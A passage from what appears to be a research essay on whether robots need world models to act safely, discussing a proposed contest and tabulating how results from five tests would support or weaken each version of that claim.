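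The factory arm with a laser scanner already achieves something like the first level, and benchmarks such as *LIBERO-MAX* let researchers test many different robots on the same changes. A contest that widens the tasks until the robots without world models become unsafe would be new.

The contest's main weakness is that teams without a world model may fail for lack of money, data or imagination, so a later team could still succeed. The result is more convincing if well-funded teams stop improving over several rounds while the robot with a world model keeps advancing. If that robot fails at the same level, the contest gives no reason to think the others failed because they lacked a world model.

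### What the results would mean for each version of the claim

The table covers only the tasks and hazards that researchers test. One counterexample can refute the claim, but no number of trials can prove it. "Weakens" in Tests 1 and 5 is therefore close to a refutation if inspectors have confirmed that the robot has no world model, while "supports" is always a weaker verdict. The results mostly don't affect the designers' version of the claim, because engineers' knowledge shapes the robots in every test.

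| Test and result | Encoded | Trained-in | Consulted | Designers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the robot that consults its model is safe | Untouched | Supports | Supports | Untouched |
| 1. The robot that predicts only in training is also safe, but the copying robot isn't | Untouched | Supports | Weakens | Untouched |
| 1. The copying robot is safe | Untouched | Weakens | Weakens | Untouched |
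| 2. Only robots that consult a model change their choices correctly | Supports slightly | Untouched | Supports | Untouched |
| 2. A robot that predicts nothing before it moves changes its choices correctly | Supports slightly | Untouched | Weakens | Untouched |
| 3. Altering the model changes the robot's safety as predicted | Untouched | Untouched | Supports slightly | Untouched |
| 3. The robot stays safe and useful with its model off | Untouched | Untouched | Weakens | Untouched |
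| 3. Removing the engineers' speed cap raises harm as they predicted | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Supports slightly |
| 4. The procedure recovers an accurate model from a safe robot | Supports slightly | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| 4. The procedure recovers nothing | Weakens slightly | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| 5. A robot that consults no model is safe at the highest level | Untouched | Weakens, if the robot is in the stricter category | Weakens | Untouched |
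| 5. All such robots fail at a level where the robot with a model is safe | Untouched | Supports slightly | Supports | Untouched |
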